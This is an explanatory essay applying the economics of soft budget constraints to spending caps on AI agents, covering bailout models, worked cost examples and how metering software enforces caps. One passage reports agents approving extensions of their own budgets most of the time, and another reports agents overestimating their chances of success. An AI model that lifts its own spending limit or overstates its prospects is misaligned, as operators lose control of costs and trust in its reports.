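# Soft budget constraints and whether spending caps restrain AI agents

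## What a budget cap is, and what makes one soft

A budget cap is a stated maximum on what someone may spend. People and companies that run AI agents set caps on money, computing and time that they can usually raise. Economists call a spending limit a "soft budget constraint" when the spender can expect someone to lift it once the money runs out. The term comes from work on state-owned firms in Hungary in the 1970s, and economists have since applied it to banks, hospitals and governments. It also fits much of what happens when an AI agent reaches its cap before finishing the job.

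Suppose a programmer gives an agent a $5 budget to repair some faulty software. The agent reads files, edits code and reruns the tests, but two tests still fail when the money runs out. The tool stops the agent and offers to raise the limit. The programmer enters a higher figure, and the agent resumes where it stopped. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes this arrangement for Copilot, the company's coding assistant. If a script launched the agent and nobody is at the keyboard, the run ends at the limit.

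The programmer's final bill might be $8 or $15. The $5 cap was somewhat useful because it made her look at the work and decide again, but it didn't limit her spending. If she knew all along that she would pay more, the cap may not have affected how she set the task either.

### Agents, tokens and bills

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its cap. At each step, the software sends text to the model and gets text back. Vendors measure this text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and commonly charge per token. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes.

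A run is one task from the first call to the model to the last. Microsoft, in an account of its own cost-control system, writes the price of a run as a sum over those calls:

cost of a run = sum over calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The number of calls is the number of sequential steps multiplied by the number of sub-agents (helpers that the first agent launches) working in parallel. At the prices above, a step in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs $0.40 plus $0.08, or 48 cents. A job of 20 such steps costs $9.60. If the agent gets poor search results, retries and needs 200 steps, the job costs $96, and four sub-agents that each take 200 steps would cost $384. Many real bills are lower because rereading text that the vendor has cached costs only 20 cents per million tokens. Each call costs little, but the operator seldom knows beforehand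 how many there will be.

The narrowest budget caps apply to a single run. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for software that runs agents, gives an example with limits of $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes of working time. The run ends when it reaches any one of them. An operator can also cap particular agents within a run, and agents assigned to the same named budget share one allowance. If each agent had a separate copy of the budget, a run could multiply its allowance by launching more agents.

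Caps on people are usually monthly. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI after a year in which firms had encouraged them to use it as much as possible. A November memo at Salesforce set budgets of $100 to $1,000 a month, depending on role, for staff in sales, customer success and services (Business of GTM, *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000*, 2026). The team and the whole company may also have caps. A single request can fall under all of them, and under GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* the cap with the least money left applies, so an employee with $5 left in her own budget cannot spend the full $5 if the company's budget has only $1 left.

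### The firms that never closed

In the 1970s, Hungary was trying out market reforms inside a socialist economy, and managers of state-owned firms now had a stake in their firms' profits. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, noticed that firms that lost money year after year stayed open because the state always covered their losses. In textbook economics, a household's budget constraint means that it cannot spend more than it has. These firms had such a constraint in their accounts, but it did not stop them from overspending, so Kornai called it soft. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, traces the term to lectures Kornai gave in Stockholm in 1976. The first paper on it followed in 1980, adapted from a chapter of his book *Economics of Shortage*.

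*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) lists subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credit (loans on terms that an ordinary lender would refuse) among the ways to soften a firm's budget constraint. Kornai cared most about how this softening changed firms' behaviour. A manager who expects the state to pay has little reason to economise when prices rise. Gérard Roland, in an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*, explains Kornai's broader conclusion that firms kept asking for more inputs almost regardless of price, and that their combined demand produced general shortages.

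Kornai also treated softness as a matter of degree. The higher the subjective probability that someone else will cover the excess, the softer the constraint. Subjective probability matters because people plan based on what they believe. Suppose two employees have the same monthly cap of $200, but one believes the finance department grants one in ten requests for more money, and the other believes it grants nine in ten. The second can start a $400 project reasonably confident of finishing it, while the first would be foolish to try.

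By the end of the twentieth century, economists were using the term for many different things, and Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) set out to clarify it in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*. Their definition involves two organisations, which can be called the recipient and the supporter. The recipient has to cover its spending from its own resources. Its constraint is hard if no one else makes up a deficit, so that a lasting deficit forces it to shrink or close. Its constraint is soft if the supporter is ready to cover all or part of the deficit, often because rescue has come to look cheaper than collapse.

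The recipient has to be able to count on this readiness. If a government unexpectedly saves a firm after a flood, the firm cannot have planned around the help, so on this view its constraint was not soft. Kornai (2014), looking back over four decades of research in *The soft budget constraint*, objected to confining the idea to socialist firms but also held that single bailouts do not by themselves produce the syndrome. A first rescue and a fifth look the same in the accounts, so an outside observer has difficulty telling whether the recipient had come to expect the help.

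Much of the relevant evidence is published under terms other than "soft budget constraint." Guriev searched the economics papers in JSTOR, a digital library of journals, and found that use of the phrase peaked in 1996 and had fallen to its mid-1980s level by 2017. He suggests that after the 2008 financial crisis, economists wrote instead about bailouts and moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

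### Who is the recipient when an agent spends?

In the programmer's case, the obvious recipient is the agent, and the supporter is the operator who raises the limit. An operator can also let the agent decide whether to raise the limit. When Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tried this, the agent approved its own extension 97% or 79% of the time, depending on the wording.

More often the recipient is a person. On Anthropic's plan for large companies, an employee can click a button to request a higher monthly limit, and an administrator approves or denies the request. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* suggests that a company could automatically approve requests from employees whose current limit is below some threshold. The employee is the recipient, and the company, through its administrator or finance department, is the supporter. An employee who knows of such a policy has good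 reason to treat the initial limit as provisional. A whole team can also be the recipient, with head office as the supporter.

The company may in turn be a recipient, with the vendor as its supporter. If an agent loops all weekend and runs up a $30,000 bill, and the vendor writes off most of it, the vendor has covered an excess. A customer who could foresee the write-off had a soft constraint. A vendor that raises a spending limit and bills the customer for the extra spending has not covered any excess. For instance, Anthropic's support staff can raise a customer's spending limit, but the customer still pays.

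These pairs can stack, as when a company caps an employee's spending and she caps her agents'. She may hold every agent strictly to $5 a run and still launch forty runs in a week, because she expects the company to top up her monthly allowance. The firm cap on each agent limits only a single run, while the total depends on her own cap, which is soft.

The comparison with Hungarian firms is imperfect in several ways. Kornai, Maskin and Roland reserve the term for pairs of organisations. A customer and its vendor qualify, and a business unit and its head office come close, but an employee does not qualify and software certainly doesn't. Kornai's looser 1986 definition covered any economic unit, including a household, so it can include an employee. Neither definition was written for an operator who raises a limit she set for herself. She is on both sides of the transaction, so her problem looks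 more like a dieter's lack of self-control than a ministry's rescue of a firm.

Unlike a factory, an agent also usually has no income or assets. A factory's deficit is the gap between its costs and its sales; the closest equivalent for an agent is spending beyond its allowance. A factory manager loses their job if the firm closes, but an agent faces no similar loss when it halts. The loss falls on the operator, who has paid for an incomplete result.

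The expectation of rescue is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI agents. A factory manager remembers last year's rescue, but an agent that begins each run with no record of earlier ones cannot learn from them in that way. An operator might still mention past increases to the cap in the instructions, or keep notes that the agent reads, and training could conceivably leave a habit of carrying on. The theory therefore applies with most confidence to the people and departments around the agent, and experiments are needed to find out whether it applies to the agent itself.

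### What looks soft and is not

Operators raise caps for ordinary reasons, such as having set them too low, so a raise doesn't prove that a constraint is soft. GitHub counts Copilot usage in credits worth one cent each and warns that most calls to a model cost more than 20 credits. An operator who didn't know this and set a limit of 25 would hit it almost at once. If she then raises it to 300, she is correcting an estimate. A fair test is whether she would have chosen 300 at the start had she known the price of a call. One such correction is little reason to expect the next cap to be raised, but if every cap turns out to have been "too low", the people subject to them will come to expect it.

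A planned instalment is a different case. Suppose an operator is willing to spend $50 in all. She releases $10 for a written plan and intends to release the other $40 only if the plan is sound. The second payment was part of the design, so the arrangement is soft only if she would release the $40 whatever the plan looked like. Real schemes can be hard to classify. According to a leaked memo summarised in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the consulting firm Accenture funds $29 of Claude use per person each month and charges any authorised use above that to a project budget. Accenture denies that the figure is a firm limit. The scheme resembles an instalment plan, and how soft it is depends on how often the people who authorise the extra money refuse.

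Insurance also covers overspending that the buyer could foresee. Suppose a company pays an insurer $300 a month to bear agent charges above $5,000. If a runaway run costs $9,000, the insurer owes $4,000. The buyer may well grow careless, as insured people do, but it paid for the cover in advance at a price meant to reflect the risk, whereas a state firm paid no premium for its rescue.

Software documents also use "soft" in at least three other senses. In JumpCloud's *Compute Budgeting vs. Legacy Quotas in AI*, a soft limit triggers an alert. An administrator might get a message when $80 of a $100 budget has been spent, but the work continues. GitHub calls Copilot's session limits soft because a response already under way is allowed to finish, so a session with a $5 limit may cost $5.10. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents consume, soft enforcement means telling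 the agent how much it has left and relying on it to economise, which it may fail to do.

Kornai's sense of "soft" depends on whether anyone will pay more, which none of the senses above addresses. Docker's software ends a run when it crosses its budget and offers no prompt to continue, but an operator who raises the budget in the configuration file every time this happens has a soft constraint in Kornai's sense. A student with $20 of prepaid credit, no other money and nobody to ask has a hard constraint even if she has set nothing stricter than a warning at $16, because her work has to stop when the $20 is spent.

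## Why a funder pays again after refusing in advance

A funder can sincerely refuse to spend more than a fixed sum and still spend more once the sum runs out. Before paying anything, it must decide whether a project is worth its whole cost. After the first payment, it can't recover that money, so only the remaining cost matters. Economists call a judgement made before any spending "ex ante" and one made after some of the money has been spent "ex post". A funder has a commitment problem if it would gain by ruling out a rescue ex ante but prefers to rescue the project ex post.

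Schaffer (1989), in *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, studied this problem between the central authority of a planned economy and its firms. In his model, the centre first announces that it will not cover losses. A firm's manager then decides how hard to work at cutting costs. If the firm makes a loss, the centre must either cover it or close the firm. If paying costs the centre 20 and closing the firm costs it 30 in lost output and jobs, the centre will pay, whatever it announced. The manager can work this out in advance, so he ignores the announcement and works less hard at cutting costs, and the firm makes a loss.

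In Ilya Segal's harsher version, a firm stays unprofitable on purpose. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) describes a monopoly that could become profitable by making a free investment. Suppose it would earn 10 with the investment and lose 5 without it, but the public would still be 40 better off if it kept producing. The government would then pay up to 40 to keep it open. If the monopoly can bargain for half of that, it has 15 left after covering its loss, which is more than the 10 it would earn by investing.

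In both stories the funder is a state that cares about jobs or the public. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, note that the early models showed how soft constraints cause waste under central planning, but did not explain why commitment should be harder there than in a decentralised economy. In a later model built to answer that question, even a lender interested only in profit pays twice.

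### Good projects and poor projects

Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) starts with an entrepreneur who needs a lender's money to fund a project. The entrepreneur knows whether the project is good or poor, but the lender cannot tell. Kornai, Maskin and Roland restated the model in their 2003 survey and added a liquidation value, which is what the lender can recover from a project it stops.

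Every project costs 1 to set up. A good project finishes on that money and returns more than 1. A poor project is still unfinished when the money runs out, and only then does the lender learn that it is poor. The lender can put in another 1 and eventually receive P, or it can stop and recover the liquidation value L. It gains by refinancing if

P − 1 > L

The set-up cost is missing from this test because the lender has already paid it. A poor project was worth starting, however, only if its return covers both payments:

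P − 2 > 0

If P lies between 1 + L and 2, the lender will refinance a project that it would never have funded had it known what it was getting. (Strictly, the ex ante test should also count whatever the entrepreneur gains privately. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that poor projects lose money even with this included.)

The entrepreneur's side of the model determines whether poor projects turn up at all. Suppose she gets a private benefit C from a finished project, such as a better reputation, and suffers a private loss D if the lender stops it. She thinks the lender will refinance with probability s. She will submit a poor project if

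s × C − (1 − s) × D > 0, or equivalently s > D / (C + D)

The probability s is the degree of softness, much as Kornai described it in 1986. In the simplest version of the model, s is either 0 or 1 because everyone can work out whether refinancing will be worthwhile.

Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that soft budget constraints are "normal", since they require only sunk costs and a lender who responds to those costs. They see the puzzle as how any lender manages to refuse, and they looked for the answer in splitting finance among several lenders.

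### A $100 agent run

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a company lets its employees launch agents to modernise old programs, with a cap of $100 on each run. A good run finishes within the cap and produces work worth $200. A poor run produces work worth $150, but only if the company raises the cap once, by $100. If the company stops a poor run at the original cap, it is left with partial edits worth $10.

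| Run | Spent | Value of the work | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $100 | $200 | gain of $100 |
| Poor, cap raised | $200 | $150 | loss of $50 |
| Poor, stopped at the cap | $100 | $10 | loss of $90 |

When a poor run reaches its cap, spending another $100 produces work worth $150, a gain of $50, while stopping yields $10. The company should therefore raise the cap. But the run costs $200 in total and returns $150, so the company would have been $50 better off if it had never started the run.

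The programme can still be worthwhile even if the company is unable to refuse more money. If the company cannot tell good runs from poor ones and raises the cap on every poor one, it gains $100 on each good run and loses $50 on each poor one. Launching every run at least breaks even overall if a third or more of the runs are good.

A strict cap does worse than granting raises if employees keep launching the same runs. Each poor run now loses $90, and the company needs about 47% of runs to be good to break even. If 60 of 100 runs are good, the company makes $4,000 with raises and $2,400 with refusals. If employees respond to the refusals by launching none of the 40 poor runs, it makes $6,000. In this model, refusing is therefore better than granting raises only if it deters at least 18 of the 40 poor runs, and more than that if it also deters some good ones, each of which would have earned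 $100.

A company that handles many runs might refuse to raise a cap now so that employees believe its caps later. Refusing costs it $40, because it would gain $50 by paying and only $10 by refusing. Each poor run that an employee later decides not to launch saves the company $50, so one such decision would more than cover the cost, provided employees hear about the refusal and expect the company to refuse again. Maskin points out that models of this kind assume, without explaining why, that a reputation for toughness fails. That assumption looks reasonable for someone who launches a run now and then, but less reasonable for a finance department that deals with hundreds of requests a month.

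### Who has to believe the refusal

A funder's refusal to pay again prevents poor runs only if whoever chooses the runs believes it, has some idea which runs are poor, and loses something when one stops. An agent usually meets none of these conditions.

Most agents don't choose their tasks. *Agent Contracts* also points out that software typically creates an agent for one task and then discards it, so nobody can usefully penalize it for overspending. An agent that launches sub-agents has some choice, because it decides which runs to start. It would take experiments to find out whether the prospect of more money changes what such an agent does.

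Agents are also poor judges of their own prospects. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks. Before each attempt, they asked an agent built on the same model to inspect the code and estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. The researchers also measured how often an agent gave a higher estimate to a task that the model went on to solve than to one that it failed. Guessing at random would score 50%, and the three models scored 53%, 62% and 64%. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but these agents knew far less about their chances than the entrepreneur in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, who knows for certain what kind of project she has.

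The person who launches the run fits the model better. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which agents often attempted the same software problem several times. Repeated attempts at a problem mostly ended the same way. Predictions based only on how other attempts at the same problem had gone ranked successes above failures 97% of the time. The data record success and failure, which is not quite the model's distinction between cheap and expensive runs, but they suggest that a poor run largely results from a poor choice of task. An employee who has watched agents struggle with a particular program probably knows something that the finance department doesn't. An employee new to the program lacks that advantage. Predictions based on simple features of the problem's written description, such as its length, ranked successes above failures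 only 57% of the time.

Whether this employee will avoid launching a poor run depends on what she stands to lose. Suppose a finished poor run is worth $30 to her in credit with her manager, while a stopped one wastes $10 of her time. She will launch a run she knows is poor if she thinks the chance that the cap will be raised is above 10 / (30 + 10), or 25%. A company that grants half of all requests won't deter her, because it would have to refuse at least three in four to do so.

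If the company pays for the tokens and a stopped run costs the employee nothing, D is zero and any chance that the cap will be raised is enough for her to launch the run. If she has some use for the partial edits, she'll launch it even when she is sure of a refusal. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly argue that the threat of termination doesn't deter an entrepreneur who gains even from a terminated project. The cap on a run therefore deters an employee more if the spending also comes out of an allowance she'd like to use for something else.

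By contrast, an operator who launches runs with her own money bears the whole $50 loss on a poor run. She won't start one she recognises as poor, even if she knows she would raise the cap later, so she doesn't need the threat of a refusal to deter her. Her losses come from runs she thought were good and from wrong forecasts of what it would cost to finish them.

Expecting a refusal can also change how people prepare a run. Dewatripont and Maskin say their results would be much the same if a project's length depended on effort that the lender couldn't see. Suppose an hour spent writing clear instructions would turn a poor run into a good one. An employee has more reason to spend that hour if they expect a refusal than if they count on the cap being raised. The same runs start either way, but more finish within $100 when employees expect a refusal.

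In principle, the company could pay employees to withdraw poor runs instead of threatening to stop them. Withdrawing a poor run saves the company $50 and costs the employee her $30 of credit, so a payment of $35 would leave both better off. Employees with good runs would turn it down if finishing were worth more than $35 to them. Dewatripont and Maskin consider such a payment and rule it out because it would attract a third type of applicant, whose project is so bad that no lender would refinance it. Similarly, an employee could repeatedly propose hopeless runs and collect $35 for withdrawing each one.

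### Other reasons to pay

Kornai, Maskin and Roland's survey gives six motives for a rescue, and profit is only one of them. A funder may hope to recover some of what it has already put in. A government may want to avoid the unpopularity of a large employer closing, or it may feel responsible for its firms, as a parent does for a child. Officials may want to protect their own reputations if something they backed is about to fail publicly. The rescue may also be meant to stop the failure from spreading to other firms or banks, or the recipient may have bribed somebody.

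In the $100 example, the operator pays again in the hope of recovering value, a motive any operator can have. Concern for reputation can also play a part inside a company. A manager who promised that agents would modernise the old programs by March would rather approve another $100 than report that a run had produced nothing. Stopping a run can also disrupt other teams' work. If an agent halts halfway through moving a database, other teams may find that their software no longer works, and stopping could cost the company far more than the remaining tokens would.

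A company that has told its staff to use AI may raise a spending cap out of something like paternalism, because it doesn't want to leave them without AI for the last week of the month. The political motive mostly takes the form of office politics, with department heads defending their own projects. Bribery over a $100 increase in a cap seems unlikely, though an administrator may well approve requests from friends more quickly.

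Each of these motives gives the funder more reason to pay. Maskin and Xu show that a government valuing employment as well as profit will refinance more readily than a bank. Suppose a finished poor run were worth only $105 to the company. The company would gain $5 by approving a raise and $10 by stopping, so it would refuse. But if a stopped run would also cause the manager who decides $20 worth of embarrassment, he would lose $10 by stopping and gain $5 by approving the raise, so he would approve it.

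The operator's software may present this choice to her directly. When a run exceeds its budget, for example, Docker's software shows a message with the amounts and the exact setting to raise. By then she has already spent the first $100, and the next $100 looks like good value.

### When a raise is the right decision

Many people who build agents would say that raising a budget is often good management rather than something to regret. An operator learns from a run, and if she could never act on what she learned, she would have to fix every budget when she knew least. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science (2026)* similarly argues that an agent near the end of its budget should be able to simplify its approach or negotiate for more resources, because stopping it may throw away plans and knowledge it has built up.

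The objection is clearly right when nobody could have known at the start which runs were poor, because refusing raises cannot then keep out poor runs while letting good ones through. If 60 runs in 100 are good, the company does best to launch them all and raise the cap on the other 40, since each raise saves it $40, even though it will later wish it had skipped those runs. The case against raises depends on somebody having known at the start which runs were poor, or having been able to find out cheaply.

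An agent may also discover a reason to finish that the operator didn't know about at the start. For example, it might find that the old program has a serious security flaw, which raises the value of completing the work to $500. The operator would have budgeted $200 for the job if she had known about the flaw.

More often she learns something less definite. Suppose she cannot be sure that a second $100 will finish the run. With probability q it does, and the work is worth $150. Otherwise she still has only the $10 of partial edits. The raise beats stopping if

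150q + 10(1 − q) − 100 > 10

which requires q to be above 5/7, or about 71%. An operator who raises the cap on the runs that pass this test, and stops the others, is using what she has seen. One who raises the cap every time is not, even if each raise comes with a plausible story. She can check which she is doing by asking what the run would have had to look like for her to refuse.

The recorded runs suggest that a funder can learn little from early progress. Srinivasan and colleagues looked at each run after 20,000 tokens, when most agents had already run some tests. None of the methods they tried predicted which attempts at the same problem would succeed better than a coin toss. Predictions across different problems reached 61%, compared with 57% from the problem description alone. By 40,000 tokens, predictions for attempts at the same problem had improved to 54% in their largest dataset.

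*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had more success with small models trained on finished runs. Its monitor reads an agent's last three steps at regular intervals and stops the run if failure looks likely enough. With GPT-5.6 Luna working on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, it stopped only 5% of the failing runs, kept 99% of the successful ones, and cut the cost per solved problem by 4.5%. On a more expensive set of problems it cut that cost by 24%, but it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor may be recognising hard problems more than bad attempts, since each model attempted each problem only once. Either is useful to an operator deciding whether to pay or give up. The agent's own warnings could also help, although *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they tend to come late.

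If the operator is going to have an agent finish the job either way, the evidence favours continuing the current run. Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded runs to compare letting an agent carry on with stopping it at 20,000 tokens and starting again, under the same total cap. With 75,000 tokens in all, agents that carried on solved 46% of the problems in the largest dataset, compared with 42% when the researchers restarted the runs that looked least promising. Carrying on solved more problems at lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried. A new run has to read the same files again with less of the budget left. The researchers did not put a value on a solved problem, so their results don't show whether the job is worth doing at all.

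A new run does better if it starts with work saved from the old one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stops runs it predicts will fail, extracts their partial progress and passes it to a fresh attempt. In one test, letting every run continue solved 66.6% of problems, stopping and restarting from nothing solved 66.8%, and restarting with the saved edits solved 71.8%.

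In the 2003 survey's version of the model, saving the edits increases the liquidation value, which makes stopping more attractive. If the company in the example could get $60 of use from a stopped poor run instead of $10, stopping would lose $40, while a raise would still lose $50. Refusing the raise would then be in the company's own interest, so employees would have good reason to expect it to refuse.

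A firm refusal also discourages slow projects of high value. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third type of project to their model, one that needs two payments and is very profitable. At the halfway point, the lender cannot tell it from a poor one. Entrepreneurs who could carry out such a project can instead choose a quick, moderately profitable one, and they will do so if they expect the lender to refuse a second payment.

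Suppose capable employees can choose between the good run, which gains $100, and a longer run that costs $200 and produces work worth $350, a gain of $150. If the company never raises a cap, they choose the shorter run, and employees with only poor runs to offer don't propose them. If it always raises the cap, capable employees choose the longer run, but the company also loses $50 on every poor run. Always raising the cap is the better policy once more than half of the employees are capable. Dewatripont and Maskin found that an economy could settle into either pattern. Where lenders expect unfinished projects to be poor, they refuse to refinance them. Capable entrepreneurs then avoid long projects, so the unfinished projects are poor, as the lenders expected.

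## How an agent's spending is metered and stopped

A company that has decided to refuse an agent more money still needs software that can stop the agent at its cap. This is difficult because nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the model finishes writing. Software that checks the balance before a call has to rely on an estimate and usually leaves some of the budget unspent. It can use the real price if it checks after the call, but by then the agent may already have exceeded the cap.

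### One call from estimate to bill

Suppose an agent has spent $3.90 of its $5 cap, which leaves $1.10. Its next call will send the model 50,000 tokens, which cost $0.40 to read at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The length of the model's answer isn't known in advance, but the software can set a maximum. If the maximum is 8,000 tokens, the answer costs at most $0.32.

The software therefore reserves $0.72, which leaves $0.38 for anything else the agent does in the meantime. The model writes 2,000 tokens, and the vendor sends back the answer with a count of the tokens used. The software calculates from this count that the call cost $0.48 and returns the unused $0.24 to the balance, which is now $0.62. The next call would again need a reservation of $0.72, so the software refuses it, and the run ends with $4.38 spent.

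The refused call would probably have cost about $0.48, so the agent could have afforded it. The operator could allow the call by lowering the maximum answer length to 5,000 tokens, which would reduce the reservation to $0.60. However, the vendor still charges for an answer that is cut off at the maximum.

Many tools skip the reservation and compare spending with the cap after each call. The agent then goes from $4.38 to $4.86, which is still under $5, and makes another call that takes it to $5.34. If calls run one at a time, the overshoot is never more than the price of the last call. Here it is 34 cents, but a call that sends 400,000 tokens of documents costs $3.20 for the input alone.

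*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared six controls on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly. Khan, an independent researcher, ran the task 30 times under each control with a cap of two cents. Spending stayed within the cap in every run under Khan's own software, which reserves money before each call, and exceeded it in every run under the other five controls. Two of those five counted money, but only after each call. The other three limited the number of steps or turns, which doesn't reliably limit cost when some steps are much more expensive than others. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under a step or turn limit reached nearly 14 times the cap.

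The thirty runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Khan had turned off the randomness in the models' answers and the runs were almost identical. But in 160 further runs with varying amounts of randomness, the reserving software again stayed within the cap and refused no call it should have allowed. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did just as well. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit with very little code, if that code runs before each call.

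*Agent Contracts* compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents in January 2026. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none could cap spending in money. An operator who wanted a $5 cap had to guess the price of a step and convert the cap into a step limit, or write her own code to enforce it.

### What the estimate misses

Reserving money keeps an agent within its cap only if the reservation is at least as large as the bill. This is hard to guarantee with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors charge for the reasoning even when they hide it from the customer, and Khan warns that the maximum set for the answer may not limit it. Suppose the model in the example generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its 2,000-token answer. The call then costs $1.28 instead of the $0.72 reserved, and the run ends at $5.18.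 Early attempts to estimate the cost of reasoning were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Some vendors let the customer limit reasoning separately, and Khan recommends relying on that setting first.

The vendor's count of tokens used can also be incomplete. Khan cites four bug reports of this kind from users of Pydantic AI, an agent framework. If the software cancels an answer partway through, the final count may never arrive. A vendor may also add text to a request after receiving it, change how it divides text into tokens, or raise its prices during a long run. Any of these can leave the operator's record lower than the real bill, so the software keeps approving calls after the budget is spent.

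An operator can guard against such surprises by reserving more than she expects to need. Khan's default estimator measures a request in bytes, which is quick but crude, and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, though the median was 2.5 times. This ties up money when the customer pays in advance. Khan calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens before each call lowered it to nearly 1, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to every call.

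Large reservations also leave part of the cap unspent. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. It had to refuse some, because all 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, but the unspent money would have covered about five more at the average price. If the cap is smaller than the reservation for a single call, the software refuses every call and the agent never starts.

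### Sub-agents that share a balance

The overshoot can be much larger when several sub-agents spend from the same balance at once. Khan reproduced the fault on a small scale, with three sub-agents and a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent had one call to make, which the software estimated at 31 units but actually cost 23.

In the unguarded version, each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded its spending afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded its spending, so each correctly found 60 units available and made its call. Together they spent 3 × 23 = 69 units.

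One remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve what it needs. The first sub-agent reserves 31 units, leaving 29, so the software rejects the others' requests. Another remedy is to divide the budget before the sub-agents start, so that they have no shared balance to misread.

| Version | Cap (units) | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
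|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided equally | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided equally | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan also tried a second version with a lock and a shorter prompt, which stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. The runs were again nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it would occur in practice.

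The safe versions got less done at the lower cap. Two calls would have fitted within 60 units, but the lock allowed only one because the estimates were high. Dividing the 60 units equally gave each sub-agent 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none of them did anything. The unguarded version is harmless when the cap covers every call, so a developer who tests it with a high cap may never notice the fault.

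The possible overshoot grows with the number of sub-agents. If forty of them share a balance of $1 and each checks it before making a 48-cent call, all forty may find the balance sufficient and spend $19.20 in total.

Khan's software guards against a programmer who forgets the lock. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a sub-agent, so the programmer learns of the mistake before the program runs. But seven or eight in ten of the incidents Khan collected involved frameworks written in Python, which has no such check.

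### Dividing a budget among agents

*Agent Contracts* turns the division of a budget into a general rule. If an agent with a budget R gives budgets R₁, R₂ and so on to its sub-agents, then

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R

An agent with $5 can give its three sub-agents $2, $2 and $1, but it can't give each of them $5. The sub-agents can divide their shares further under the same rule and hand back what they don't use.

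The rule sets how much each agent may spend but does not prevent it from spending more. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that *Agent Contracts* recorded no breach of the rule in a test with three agents and 50 topics. But the *Agent Contracts* monitor checks spending between actions, so a single expensive call can take an agent past its share.

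Zhu and Wang focus mainly on lost messages. Suppose a user authorises two payments, and the coordinating agent allows workers A and B to make one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed and transfers its allowance to B, which pays again. Then A's original request goes through. Three payments have now gone out, although the allowances never added up to more than two.

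If an agent's software stops waiting for a model's answer and tries again, the vendor may finish both answers and charge for both. Software that returned the money it reserved for the abandoned call to the budget will then show a balance that is too high.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep the money for an uncertain payment out of reach until somebody establishes what happened to it. Every part of the budget has to be in one of six states:

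available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while one agent is passing it to another, and committed once a payment has definitely gone through. The money for A's lost request would be in quarantine. It could return to the balance only with proof that no payment took place, no matter how long the coordinator had waited. If no proof ever came, the system would write it off as forfeited, so a run on an unreliable network could stop with part of its budget unspent.

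Agents that lose contact with one another face a similar restriction. If two branches of a job share $3 that nobody has assigned to either, and the connection between them fails, neither can safely spend it because the other might be doing so. Each branch can use only what it received beforehand. When branches join, shared money must be counted only once. If two branches pass their work to the same reviewer, and both refer to the same $3, the reviewer has $3 to spend, not $6.

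Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget, provided every payment goes through a gateway that enforces it. They checked the design by computer and by crashing two communicating programs at awkward moments. They did not test it with live models or in a working business, so it is unclear how much money would be quarantined in ordinary use.

### Sixty-three overruns

To find out how budgets fail in practice, Khan searched the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects for building or running agents. Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Each project also had some kind of budget or token limit, or a report of runaway spending. Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", looked at 167 reports and kept 110.

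Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, in which a user described a real case of excessive spending. In another 28, the developers acknowledged that a control was missing or broken. Fourteen were requests for a budget feature, and five were hard to classify.

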